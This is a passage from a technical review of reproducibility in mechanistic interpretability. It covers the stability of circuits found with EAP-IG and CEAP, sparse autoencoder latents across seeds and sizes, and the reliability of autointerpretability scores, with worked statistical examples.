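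The error rates suggest that the experiments differed in some other way. Circuit error is the proportion of prompts on which the circuit's answer differs from the full model's. For Llama-3.2-1B on IOI, it averaged 0.66 under the bootstrap and 0.15 with new datasets. Méloux and colleagues conclude from the higher error that circuits generalise poorly to small changes in the data, but the error was also 0.65 for the same model, task and method when they compared search settings on fixed data. Resampling therefore probably did not cause the high error, and the gap between 0.561 and 0.790 has no clear interpretation. The safer conclusion is that circuits in the Llama models were unstable under the bootstrap on IOI and Greater-Than, and less so in GPT-2 small.

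### Can a better score make circuits more stable?

Wu and colleagues trace part of the instability to the way EAP-IG combines its gradients, and propose a replacement called conductance-based EAP (CEAP). EAP-IG gives every gradient on the path the same weight, although an activation may barely move in one part of the path and jump in another. CEAP multiplies each gradient by the distance that the activation actually moves in that step. With $K$ steps from the counterfactual to the original prompt, and $z^k_e$ for the edge's activation after step $k$, the score is

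$$S_{\text{CEAP}} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} (z^{k+1}_e - z^k_e)^\top \, \nabla Y(x^k).$$

The sign is the reverse of the formulas above, which makes no difference because the selection uses absolute values.

Suppose an activation moves in two steps, by 9 while the gradient is 0 and then by 1 while the gradient is 1. This changes the output by 1, and CEAP gives the edge a score of 1. EAP-IG multiplies the total movement of 10 by the average gradient of 0.5 and gives the edge a score of 5, which could rank it above an edge with a true effect of 3.

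Wu and colleagues prove that conductance always ranks branches correctly when the output is a sum of separate branches, and that integrated gradients can get the order wrong. Transformers add up the outputs of their components, but later components process the sum nonlinearly, so the proof doesn't carry over to a whole network.

They tested CEAP on four models, from GPT-2 small to Pythia-2.8B. For each task, they took four samples of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000, ran the search on each, and compared the circuits, keeping templates separate. CEAP's circuits overlapped more than EAP-IG's or about as much, depending on the model, template and circuit size, but they were not consistently more faithful. The evidence for each setting is limited because the six pairwise comparisons come from only four circuits, but the direction was the same across many settings. Part of the instability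 that Méloux and colleagues measured may therefore come from EAP-IG, and a better estimator could remove that part.

### Changing the search settings

Méloux and colleagues also kept the data fixed and ran the search with about seven combinations of settings for each model and task. They varied the approximation, the way of combining scores across prompts, and the replacement activations, and compared each circuit with the group's median circuit. The table shows cases where the two had almost no overlap. The numbers of shared edges are calculated from the circuit sizes and the Jaccard index.

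| Model and task | Median circuit | Settings of the other circuit | Other circuit | Shared edges | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Greater-Than | 28 edges, error 0.19 | EAP-IG, median score, counterfactual activations | 10 edges, error 0.20 | 3 | 0.086 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Greater-Than | 28 edges, error 0.19 | EAP-IG along activations, counterfactual activations | 17 edges, error 0.20 | 4 | 0.098 |
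| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, IOI | 6 edges, error 0.69 | Gradient at the two endpoints only | 9 edges, error 0.69 | 1 | 0.071 |
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 20 edges, error 0.11 | EAP-IG along activations | 5 edges, error 0.10 | 1 | 0.042 |

The GPT-2 small example is the most striking. Two circuits that share only one edge both agree with the full model on about 90% of prompts, so their error rates don't help choose between them. The Llama result on IOI is much less informative because both circuits, with an error of 0.69, disagree with the model on most prompts, and two poor explanations can easily have little in common.

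Differences in size also explain some of the low figures. A circuit of 5 edges can't have a Jaccard index above 0.25 with a circuit of 20, even if all 5 are in the larger one. Some tasks were also less sensitive. For Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on SVA, the lowest value was 0.53.

These results match Miller and colleagues' finding. Two of the combinations for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on IOI produced the same six edges, but the error was 0.69 with counterfactual activations and 0.82 with activations averaged at each word position.

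Circuits found with many combinations of prompts and settings still share some edges. Méloux and colleagues collected 330 circuits for Greater-Than in GPT-2 small while varying everything at once. Only 464 of the 32,491 edges appeared in any circuit, and 94 appeared in at least 30% of them. The most frequent edge, from a late MLP layer to the output, appeared in 91.5%. The circuits seem to have a small shared core and a changing periphery, a possibility that Méloux and colleagues also raise because the Jaccard index counts every edge equally.

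They also made counterfactuals by adding random noise to the input, with amplitudes from 0.01 to 5. The circuits changed with the amplitude, and the overlap between them varied most at about 0.2. A circuit found at a single noise level may therefore be specific to that level.

### Is a Jaccard index of 0.8 a sensible bar?

Méloux and colleagues recommend that anyone who publishes a circuit also report its stability under bootstrap resampling, using the average Jaccard index and the coefficient of variation of the circuit error. As a tentative minimum for calling a circuit stable, they suggest an average Jaccard index above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples. They also want researchers to vary the counterfactual, test other hyperparameters, and disclose when a mechanism appears under only one set of hyperparameters. These checks would go further than the hypothesis tests that other researchers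 have developed for circuits, which assess one fixed circuit.

What that bar requires depends on the size of the circuit. Suppose two circuits have $k$ edges each, and that $s$ edges of the first have been swapped for others in the second. They share $k - s$ edges, and together they contain $k + s$, so

$$J = \frac{k - s}{k + s}.$$

Setting $J \geq 0.8$ gives $k - s \geq 0.8k + 0.8s$, which simplifies to $k \geq 9s$, so at most one edge in nine can be swapped. A 400-edge circuit can have 44 edges swapped and still reach 0.8, but with fewer than nine edges, a single swap brings $J$ below 0.8. With six edges, for example, one swap gives 5/7, or 0.71.

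This matters for Méloux and colleagues' own results because many of their circuits are very small. Of the 51 circuits in their comparison of settings, 17 have fewer than nine edges. Hanna and colleagues aimed for circuits with 1–2% of the model's edges, which is about 325 to 650 edges in GPT-2 small. The largest circuit that Méloux and colleagues list for that model has 21.

The bar applies to the average over all pairs, so a small circuit can pass with one unstable edge. For example, a six-edge circuit might have five edges that always appear and two equally likely candidates for the sixth. Half the pairs are then identical and half have a Jaccard index of 0.71, so the average is 0.86 and the circuit passes. If two of the six places are uncertain in this way, the average is 0.73 and the circuit fails. In a 60-edge circuit with two such places, no pair would fall below 0.93.

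By this standard, seven of the eight combinations of model and task in the bootstrap experiment fail. The exception is GPT-2 small on SVA, where the search kept returning the same circuit and the listed circuit has a single edge. Its circuit error is 0.06, so one edge is apparently enough to match the full model's answer on 94% of prompts. That suggests a low error is easy to achieve on this task, so the perfect Jaccard index is probably not good evidence of a well-understood mechanism.

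A fixed threshold also treats all swaps as equally serious. Hanna and colleagues ran circuits for one task on another. The circuit for naming a capital's country and the circuit for naming a word's category had a Jaccard index of 0.58, counting components instead of edges. The category circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit reached only 0.2 on the category task. The same overlap corresponded to very different results because it matters which parts overlap. They suggest weighting each edge by its score, so researchers would have to publish the scores with the circuit.

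A more useful report would therefore give the circuit's size, how often each edge appears across the resamples, and the average Jaccard index. Readers could then see whether the variation comes from a few borderline edges or from the main route through the network.

### Different templates, different circuits

Wu and colleagues' most serious challenge is that circuits depend on the prompt template. They took 1,000 SVA prompts from different templates, found a separate circuit in GPT-2 small for each prompt, and compared every pair of circuits. The prompts fell into two groups of templates, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between the groups. They report that circuits also depended on the template for IOI and Greater-Than, and in a second model, Pythia-160M.

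One experiment applied the circuit for a sentence beginning "The senators like to watch television shows and" to a sentence beginning "The teachers the parent". The full model assigned the correct verb form in the second sentence a probability 0.12 higher than the wrong form, and that sentence's own circuit assigned it a probability 0.07 higher. The first sentence's circuit assigned the wrong form a probability 0.22 higher than the correct one.

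Wu and colleagues conclude that it may be impossible to find a complete circuit for a task, because people can express a task in countless templates. They also doubt that researchers can reliably steer a model through a task circuit when users may write prompts in untested templates. Training models with most of their weights set to zero, which other researchers have proposed as a way to get simpler circuits, did not solve the problem. As the weights became sparser, the circuits for different templates overlapped more, but so did the circuits for unrelated tasks.

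The evidence supports a weaker conclusion, because a task can have far fewer distinct circuits than templates. Wu and colleagues' SVA data has 15 pairs of templates, but the circuits fell into only two clear groups. The near-zero overlap is also an extreme case. In the code-completion models they used to study sparsity, circuits for different templates had average Jaccard indices of 0.21 to 0.45. Two random selections of the same size, about 5% of all edges, would have an index of about 0.03.

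At first sight, these results contradict the average of 0.799 that Méloux and colleagues found for paraphrases. Wu and colleagues in fact cite an earlier version of that paper as evidence that paraphrasing can change a circuit dramatically, but in the published version it was the mildest of the three changes to the prompts. There are several differences between the experiments that could explain the gap:

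- **Task.** The near-zero overlap occurred on SVA, and Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase SVA.
- **Type of change.** A paraphrase of an IOI prompt still has two names and a repetition. The SVA templates differ in grammar. In "The teachers the parent", the noun that decides the verb is the last word, while in "The book on the table" the model has to carry information forward from an earlier word. That could require different attention heads, although Wu and colleagues do not test this explanation.
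- **Circuit size.** Circuits of about 20 edges may contain only the strongest edges, which templates could share even if hundreds of weaker ones differ.
- **Averaging.** Wu and colleagues found one circuit per prompt. Méloux and colleagues averaged the scores over a whole dataset before selecting edges.

The last difference could produce high stability even if every template had its own circuit. Suppose a dataset is split evenly between two templates, and the model uses ten edges on each that it does not use on the other. A search for the 20 edges with the highest average scores would find both sets in every new dataset with the same mixture. The Jaccard index would be 1, although the model would use no more than half of the circuit on any prompt. Running the search separately on each template can reveal this, but resampling the mixture cannot.

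## How much do findings change with the random seed?

The circuits in the previous section came from networks with fixed weights. A new training seed can change either the tool, such as a sparse autoencoder or a probe, or the language model itself. If a retrained autoencoder learns different latents, the difference comes from the tool, because the language model is the same. If a retrained language model has a different circuit, both circuits may be correct, each for its own model.

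Probes usually depend little on their starting weights. Logistic regression, a common choice, normally has a single best solution for a given set of labelled examples, so the seed affects the result mostly by changing which examples are in the training set. This is consistent with *The Confidence Manifold*, where probe accuracy varied little in most cases. Autoencoder training, by contrast, has many local optima (solutions that no small change can improve), and the starting weights affect which one it reaches.

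### Matching latents between two runs

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025, published at ICLR 2026), Paulo and Belrose trained two autoencoders on one layer of Pythia-160M, a small open language model. The autoencoders differed only in their starting weights. Both had 32,768 latents and saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order.

Latents have no natural order, so a comparison has to pair them up first. Each latent has an encoder vector, which determines when it is active, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the reconstruction when it is. Paulo and Belrose proceeded as follows:

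1. Compute the cosine similarity between every decoder vector in one run and every decoder vector in the other. It is 1 for the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones.
2. Use the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity.
3. Do the same for the encoder vectors.
4. Count a latent as shared if both pairings give it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

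By this definition, the two runs shared 42% of their latents. For an autoencoder with about 131,000 latents on the larger Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Adding more runs increased the share of latents with a counterpart, but slowly. With nine autoencoders on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the latents in one run still had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Using the same seed for several autoencoders can hide this variation. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every autoencoder in its public Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed. They suspect this partly explains why an earlier study matched latents across Gemma layers so well. Noël deliberately used the same seed for six autoencoders and describes the disagreement among them as a lower bound on the disagreement that different seeds would produce.

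Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, are more optimistic. They propose to measure consistency by the average similarity after pairing, which they call the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC). For two runs with decoder vectors $a_i$ and $a'_i$ and $n$ latents each,

$$\text{PW-MCC} = \frac{1}{n}\max_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\cos\!\left(a_i, a'_{\pi(i)}\right)\right|,$$

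where $\pi$ ranges over all one-to-one pairings. On Pythia-160M they reached about 0.80. This is close to a best case, because they tried a range of settings and kept those with the highest PW-MCC over three runs.

Average similarity can be 0.80 even when many latents fall below a 0.7 threshold. If 60% of latents have a similarity of 0.95 and the rest 0.55, the average is 0.79, but 40% fall below the threshold. In Song and colleagues' breakdown of one pair of runs, about 17% of latents had a similarity below 0.58.

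In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2, changing only the starting weights. They measured each latent's stability by counting how many of the other 95 autoencoders contained a similar decoder vector. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of them.

| Study | Autoencoder | What counts as agreement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
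| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, about 131,000 latents | Same partner for encoder and decoder, both similarities at least 0.7 | 30% of latents |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M, 32,768 latents | Same | 42% of latents |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, 16,384 latents | Any decoder vector with a similarity of at least 0.7 | About 75% of latents |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M, 16,384 latents | Average decoder similarity | About 0.80 |

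The autoencoders in the table also differ in ways that affect stability. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in larger autoencoders and more after longer training.

### How much does the threshold matter?

Raising the threshold always lowers the count of stable latents, but when Gerasimov and colleagues varied it, the ranking of the autoencoder types stayed the same. Requiring one-to-one pairing matters far less. Gerasimov and colleagues got almost the same result by taking each latent's nearest neighbour instead, and so did Paulo and Belrose.

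Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, give an extreme example. They compared autoencoders trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with one trained on 500 million. For one type at 5 million tokens, the encoder and decoder pairings agreed on a partner for 67% of latents, but only 2% also passed the 0.7 threshold. At 50 million tokens, the figures were 83% and 29%. (This is not a test of seeds. In two of the three example pairs they print, the matched latents have the same number in both runs, which suggests that the runs shared a seed.)

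Some evidence supports a threshold near 0.7. Song and colleagues had one language model describe both latents in each pair and another rate how similar the descriptions were, from 1 to 10. The ratings averaged 4.1 for pairs of latents with a similarity between 0.34 and 0.58, and 8.3 for pairs above 0.58, although each average comes from only 20 pairs. In one of Paulo and Belrose's examples, a pair with a similarity of 0.44, one latent responded to abbreviated names of places and institutions in legal citations, while the other responded to punctuation marks. In a pair with a similarity of 0.75, the latents from both runs responded to percent signs.

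### Are TopK autoencoders less stable than ReLU ones?

Paulo and Belrose found that TopK autoencoders depended more on the random seed than ReLU autoencoders did, even with similar numbers of active latents. A TopK autoencoder activates a fixed number of latents, $k$, for each token, while the older ReLU type is trained with a penalty on total activation.

Gerasimov and colleagues found the same on GPT-2. They call a latent stable if it reappears in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. With about 62 active latents per token, 81% of the ReLU autoencoder's latents were stable and 0.3% were unstable. With 64 active latents per token, 52% of the TopK autoencoder's latents were stable and 10% were unstable. However, the ReLU autoencoder reconstructed the activations less well, explaining 83% of their variance compared with 89% for TopK.

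Song and colleagues got the opposite ranking, with TopK and the closely related BatchTopK the most consistent across seeds. They note that many latents in their ReLU autoencoder were rarely active and poorly matched, which lowered its average over all latents. That may explain part of the conflict, but the studies also used different models, layers and settings. TopK was therefore probably more seed-dependent in the autoencoders trained by Paulo and Belrose and by Gerasimov and colleagues, but this has not been established as a general rule.

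Latents that activate more often also seem to vary less between seeds. In Song and colleagues' TopK autoencoder, the average similarity between matched latents was 0.51 for the rarest group, active at most 2.4 times per million tokens, and 0.96 for the most common group. Researchers therefore have more reason to retrain with another seed when they study a rare concept than when they study a common one.

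### Changing the size of the autoencoder

Researchers choose the number of latents rather than drawing it at random, but varying it raises the same doubt about whether the latents are the model's own units. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) compared autoencoders with 768 to 98,304 latents on one layer of GPT-2 small.

Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest autoencoder, 657 had no close match in the smallest. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the smaller autoencoder had a similarity of only about 0.3. To test whether such latents carry new information, Leask and colleagues added latents from the larger autoencoder to the smaller one, a technique they call stitching. Adding latents without a close match tended to improve the reconstruction, while adding those with a close match tended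 to make it worse because the same information was counted twice.

Other latents split or combine as the size changes. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small autoencoder can use six latents, with two active for a blue square. A larger one can use nine, one for each combination, with only one active for a blue square. Training favours this sparser solution, but it has no separate latent for "blue". Leask and colleagues also trained a second autoencoder on the decoder vectors of a large one. It broke a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included science, famous people and German. The second autoencoder explained only 55% of the variance in those vectors, so the breakdown is incomplete.

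Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that a fixed set of real features exists. In their theory, an autoencoder first learns the most common features in its training data, and a larger one keeps those and adds rarer ones. They trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the latents at size 4,096 had a match of at least 0.7 in every larger autoencoder.

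This is consistent with the 657 new latents, because a larger autoencoder can keep most of a smaller one's latents and still add hundreds. Peng and colleagues looked for a small autoencoder's latents in larger ones, while Leask and colleagues looked for a larger autoencoder's latents in a smaller one.

Researchers disagree mainly about splitting. Peng and colleagues found a latent for words beginning with "a" that became less accurate in medium-sized autoencoders and recovered in large ones. The drop disappeared when they allowed the smaller autoencoders as many active latents as the largest, so the sparsity setting may cause some of the splitting that researchers attribute to size. They did not test different seeds, and their results on an embedding may not hold for the layers of a text-generating model.

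### Artefacts, or a sample from a larger set?

An unstable latent could be an artefact of the starting weights that doesn't correspond to anything the language model represents. Or the language model could represent more concepts than one autoencoder can learn, so that each run learns the common ones and a different selection of the rest.

Many of Paulo and Belrose's unmatched latents are interpretable, which offers some support for a larger set. One had a similarity of 0.10 to its partner in the other run, but its description, "abbreviated country name in United States Supreme Court case citations", scored 0.865 out of 1 for predicting when it was active. A good description is weak evidence, though, because some descriptions still scored highly when Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, where few latents were stable across seeds.

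Simulations show that latents can closely match the true features and still differ between runs. Song and colleagues generated data from 80 known features and trained autoencoders with 160 latents. The best-matching latents had an average similarity of 0.95 to the true features, but the similarity between two runs was only 0.77. With twice as many latents as features, several latents could match the same feature about equally well, and different runs produced different ones.

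Gerasimov and colleagues add a third possibility, that two runs cover the same region of activation space with different axes. Similarly, distances north and east locate a point on a map as accurately as distances northeast and northwest, though the two systems share no axis. In their simulation, 80 of 100 features pointed in unrelated directions and the other 20 lay in one plane. The 80 reappeared in nearly every run, but the 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of runs.

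Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2. The main directions spanned by the unstable latents in one run also described the unstable latents of other runs well. This would be surprising if the latents were pure noise. But the region they span is large, with an effective dimension of 59–65% of the whole space, compared with about 80% for stable latents, so some overlap could easily arise by chance. They acknowledge that their mechanism may not explain every unstable latent.

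The following tests would help separate the three explanations.

| Test | Artefact | Larger set of valid latents | Same region, different axes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train many more runs | The latent almost never returns | It returns occasionally, and the pool of distinct latents stops growing | Related latents return, but exact matches are rare |
| Stitch the latent into another run's autoencoder | Reconstruction of new text does not improve | It improves | It does not improve, because the other run already covers the region |
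| Rebuild its decoder vector from a few latents in the other run | Fails | Fails | Works |

The first test needs far more than nine runs. A valid latent that one run in a hundred learns would be missing from all eight other runs 92% of the time ($0.99^8$), and from all 95 of Gerasimov and colleagues' other runs 38% of the time. Longer training does not answer the question either, because in their main setup the share of unstable latents fell at first but levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

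For many purposes, unstable latents matter less than one would expect from their number. Gerasimov and colleagues switched off random sets of stable and unstable latents, with four times as many in the unstable sets because unstable latents are active less often. Removing the stable ones still did much more damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions. The current evidence fits a mixture of the three explanations better than any one of them, and it suggests that the artefact explanation is not enough by itself. This evidence doesn't validate any particular latent, so a researcher who bases a claim on one should retrain the autoencoder with other seeds and report how often that latent reappears.

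### Retraining the language model

Research on retrained language models began earlier than research on retrained autoencoders, but there is less of it because training a language model takes much more compute. In 2024, Gurnee and colleagues compared five GPT-2 models trained with different seeds and found that only 1–5% of neurons had counterparts in the other models that were consistently active on the same inputs. In 2025, van der Wal and colleagues released PolyPythias, a set of small Pythia models retrained with nine additional seeds per size. Other researchers can use it to make similar comparisons without training their own models.

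Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, used these models to ask what it means for two networks to have the same mechanism. The position of an attention head within its layer is arbitrary, so "layer 3, head 1" can do one job in one model and something else in the next. Trott proposes five axes along which a finding might carry over:

- **Function:** components in both models do the same job.
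- **Development:** they appear at a similar point in training.
- **Position:** they are in the same layer, or at a similar relative depth.
- **Relations:** they interact with other components in the same way.
- **Configuration:** they correspond to similar regions or structures in the model's weights.

Trott holds that two circuits must at least share a function to count as the same, and treats similarity on the other axes as further evidence. The test case was a simple kind of attention head that attends to the previous token. Trott measured each head's average attention from a token to the one before it on ten English stories, in models of four sizes with nine seeds each, at 16 points during training.

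The strongest such head developed at nearly the same time in every model, after around 1,000 training steps (2 billion tokens). Across training, the curves for different seeds of the same size had an average correlation of 0.99. The heads' location was less consistent. In the smallest model, they appeared in layer 3 with some seeds and layer 4 with others.

The correlation of 0.99 probably overstates the agreement. Any two curves that start low and rise once will correlate strongly, and few of the 16 measurements came after step 1,000. Trott also found higher peaks in larger models, but larger models have more heads, so their highest value tends to be higher anyway. As Trott acknowledges, a head's attention to the previous token does not establish what the head contributes to the predictions. The experiment is therefore evidence that one simple behaviour develops at similar times across seeds,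 but it does not show that a circuit like the one for indirect object identification would form again if the model were retrained with a different seed.

An engineer who inspects one deployed model needs to consider variation between autoencoder seeds, but not between model seeds. A researcher who makes claims about language models in general needs to consider both kinds of variation.

### What can a mean over three seeds show?

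Many papers report a mean over three seeds. Suppose three retrained autoencoders have autointerpretability scores of 0.80, 0.82 and 0.84. The mean is 0.82 and the standard deviation $s$ is 0.02. If scores follow a bell curve, the 95% confidence interval for the mean over all possible seeds is

$$\bar{x} \pm t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}} = 0.82 \pm 4.30 \times \frac{0.02}{\sqrt{3}} = 0.82 \pm 0.05,$$

or 0.77 to 0.87. The multiplier $t$ would be 1.96 if the true standard deviation were known. It is 4.30 because three values leave only two degrees of freedom for estimating the spread, and that estimate can easily be far too small.

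| Number of seeds | Multiplier $t$ | Half-width of the 95% interval, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.30 | 2.48 |
| 5 | 2.78 | 1.24 |
| 10 | 2.26 | 0.72 |
| 20 | 2.09 | 0.47 |

Going from three seeds to five halves the 95% confidence interval for the mean, if the standard deviation stays the same. The error bars that papers usually print are much narrower than the three-seed interval. With three seeds, a bar of one standard deviation on either side of the sample mean covers the true mean about 77% of the time, and a bar of one standard error covers it about 58% of the time.

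Three seeds are enough to detect a large effect. If two methods have three seeds each and similar spreads, the difference between their means has to be about 2.3 standard deviations to be significant at the 5% level. In the example, that is about 0.05, so an improvement from 0.82 to 0.90 could be significant with three seeds, but not one from 0.82 to 0.84.

The formula also assumes that scores cluster around one value. If one seed in five leads to a different solution, such as a head forming in another layer, there is a 51% chance that none of three runs will show it. The interval also reflects only the sources of randomness that the researcher varied between runs.

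Individual latents can also be unstable even when average performance is stable. Ghosh and colleagues' autoencoders often reconstructed the model's activations almost as well with 50 million tokens as with 500 million, but in the two Gemma-2-2B cases they highlight, fewer than half of the latents passed the matching test. For a claim about one latent, the relevant figure is how often that latent reappears. Even if it reappears in all of three further runs, the true rate could be as low as 37%, because a latent with that rate would reappear in all three about 5% of the time.

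## How stable are the scores given to individual latents?

Researchers can get different scores for the same latent from one evaluation to the next, even without retraining the autoencoder. Two common scores are autointerpretability scores, which rate written descriptions of latents, and ablation effects, which measure the effect of switching latents off. Researchers use both to choose latents to study and to compare types of autoencoder. Unstable scores are a bigger problem for choosing latents, because comparisons between autoencoders average over hundreds of latents, which cancels much of the noise.

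### From a latent to a score

These are the usual steps for an autointerpretability score, with the settings that van der Ben and colleagues used:

1. Run the language model and the autoencoder on a collection of texts, here 10,000 passages of 32 tokens.
2. For each latent, pick out the ten passages that activate it most strongly.
3. Show them to a language model (the explainer), which describes the latent in one or two sentences.
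4. Give the description and a set of passages to a language model acting as the scorer, which predicts where the latent is active.
5. Compare the scorer's answers with the real activations.

They tested four scores, which differ in the scorer's task.

| Score | The scorer's task | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predict how strongly the latent is active, from 0 to 10 | Correlation between predicted and real activations (0 is chance) |
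| Detection | Say which passages activate the latent | Area under the curve (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) |
| Fuzzing | Say whether the marked words in a passage fit the description | Area under the curve |
| Purity | Rate how clearly each passage expresses the described concept, from 0 to 2 | Average precision, which is high if the most strongly activating passages express the concept |

Detection and fuzzing come from *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024). Its fuzzing example uses a description about positions in American football. The marked words fit that description in one passage ("tight end") but not in another ("about" and "men").

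Each score depends on only a few passages. Detection scores yes-or-no answers on ten activating passages and ten random ones, so one answer changes the score by 0.05. Van der Ben and colleagues describe simulation as a token-level score, but the prompt they print asks for one number per passage. If they used 20 passages, as for detection, the correlations for a useless description would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.23.

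### Changing one step at a time

Van der Ben and colleagues ran the pipeline on autoencoders for Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, a multilingual Swiss model, with up to 267 latents per experiment. They varied four steps separately:

- **Corpus:** the Pile (a mixed collection on which the autoencoders were trained), C4 (web text), Wikipedia, or GitHub code.
- **Draw:** five random selections of ten passages from the 100 that activate the latent most.
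- **Explainer:** Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini.
- **Paraphrase:** the original description or one of three rewordings.

They measured stability with the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variance in scores that comes from lasting differences between latents:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}.$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance between latents and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance of one latent's score across conditions, such as draws. The invented example below gives two possible outcomes for a second draw.

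| Latent | First draw | Second draw, stable case | Second draw, unstable case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Mean | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

The means are the same in both cases, but the ICC is 0.96 in the stable case and −0.45 in the unstable one. Although a true share of variance can't be negative, an estimate can be, because the calculation subtracts the noise within latents from the observed spread between them.

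The next table gives the measured values, with Pythia-160M first and Apertus-8B second. Van der Ben and colleagues follow the common convention of calling values below 0.5 poor and values of at least 0.75 good.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
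| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Paraphrase | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Changing the passages affected the scores a great deal, and all the values for corpus and draw are poor. Rewording a description had little effect, except on fuzzing scores. One Pythia latent's description, about algebraic equations and variable assignments, was almost the same in all five draws, but its simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that this instability comes from the passages used for scoring rather than the descriptions.

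The ICC can be low even when individual scores move little, because slight noise is enough to lower it when latents all score nearly the same. Across draws, detection scores had a standard deviation of only 0.05 to 0.06 between latents, equivalent to about one answer by the scorer. The algebra latent, for example, had a detection score of 0.65 in every draw. Fuzzing averages were only slightly above the 0.5 expected from guessing, so a second run had little real difference between latents to reproduce.

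### Did the draws differ only by chance?

Van der Ben and colleagues take the negative ICC for simulation to mean that rankings are less consistent than chance. For Pythia-160M, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.07 to 0.04, so the result is also compatible with no consistency or slight positive consistency. For Apertus-8B, the interval lies just below zero (−0.09 to −0.01), but the ICC can also become negative without any reversal of the rankings if all the scores in one draw rise or fall together.

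That is what happened in this experiment, as the average simulation scores show.

| Draw | Pythia-160M | Apertus-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| 5 | −0.12 | −0.13 |

Averages over some 200 latents differ by more than half a point between draws, in almost the same pattern for two unrelated models. If the passages had been selected independently at random for each latent, the averages should have differed by only a few hundredths, so something other than chance must have distinguished the draws. One possibility is that a random seed picked the same ranks from every latent's top 100 passages, but the paper gives no explanation.

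Removing these shared shifts with a rough calculation from the published means and standard deviations gives an ICC of about 0.12 for Pythia-160M and 0.04 for Apertus-8B. Simulation scores for individual latents are therefore still unreliable, but the experiment probably exaggerates how much an ordinary redraw would change the average.

### Stable averages and changing top-ten lists

Van der Ben and colleagues warn that stable averages can hide large changes in individual latents. The simulation averages above were not stable, but the average detection score on Pythia-160M stayed between 0.61 and 0.63 in all five draws, while the list of the ten best latents changed almost completely.

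To compare such lists, the researchers divide their Jaccard index by the value expected from random selection. For the top $k$ of $N$ latents, they take the expected value to be

$$J_{\text{chance}} = \frac{k}{2N-k},$$

and they call the ratio the lift. A lift of 1 means that the lists overlap no more than random ones. The table converts their lifts for Pythia-160M into the approximate number of latents that two top-ten lists share. Random lists would share about 0.4.

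| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draw | 0.3 | 0.9 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| Explainer | 4 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Paraphrase | 7 | 9 | 3 | 9 |

A researcher who picks the ten best latents from one draw, for example to use in steering, should therefore expect nearly all of them to drop out of the top ten in the next draw. In the detection result for explainers, only one latent stayed in the top ten even though the ICC was 0.75, probably because of ties. Scores come in steps of 0.05, so many latents can be tied at the edge of the top ten, and which of them make the list is arbitrary.

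### How much variance comes from the architecture?

Researchers often compare types of autoencoder, or architectures, by their autointerpretability scores. Van der Ben and colleagues compared the variance due to architecture with the variance due to the pipeline. They treat each score as an overall mean plus a separate random shift for the latent, the corpus, the draw, the explainer, the wording and the architecture. Each kind of shift has its own variance, and the share for factor $f$ is

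$$\rho_f = \frac{\sigma_f^2}{\sigma_{\text{total}}^2}.$$

In the main text, the draw accounts for 59% of the variance in simulation scores on Pythia-160M, and architecture accounts for less than 7%. In the appendix, these shares are 50% and 2%. The four pipeline choices together account for more variance than architecture for every score on both models. The largest architecture share in the appendix is 15%, for detection on Apertus-8B.

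In the appendix, the shares of the variation for corpus, draw, explainer, paraphrase and architecture add up to about 100%, which leaves nothing for differences between latents, although the formula includes them. The draw therefore accounts for about half of the variation that the researchers assigned to those five factors, and a smaller share of the total. The shared shifts between draws probably also inflate the draw's share.

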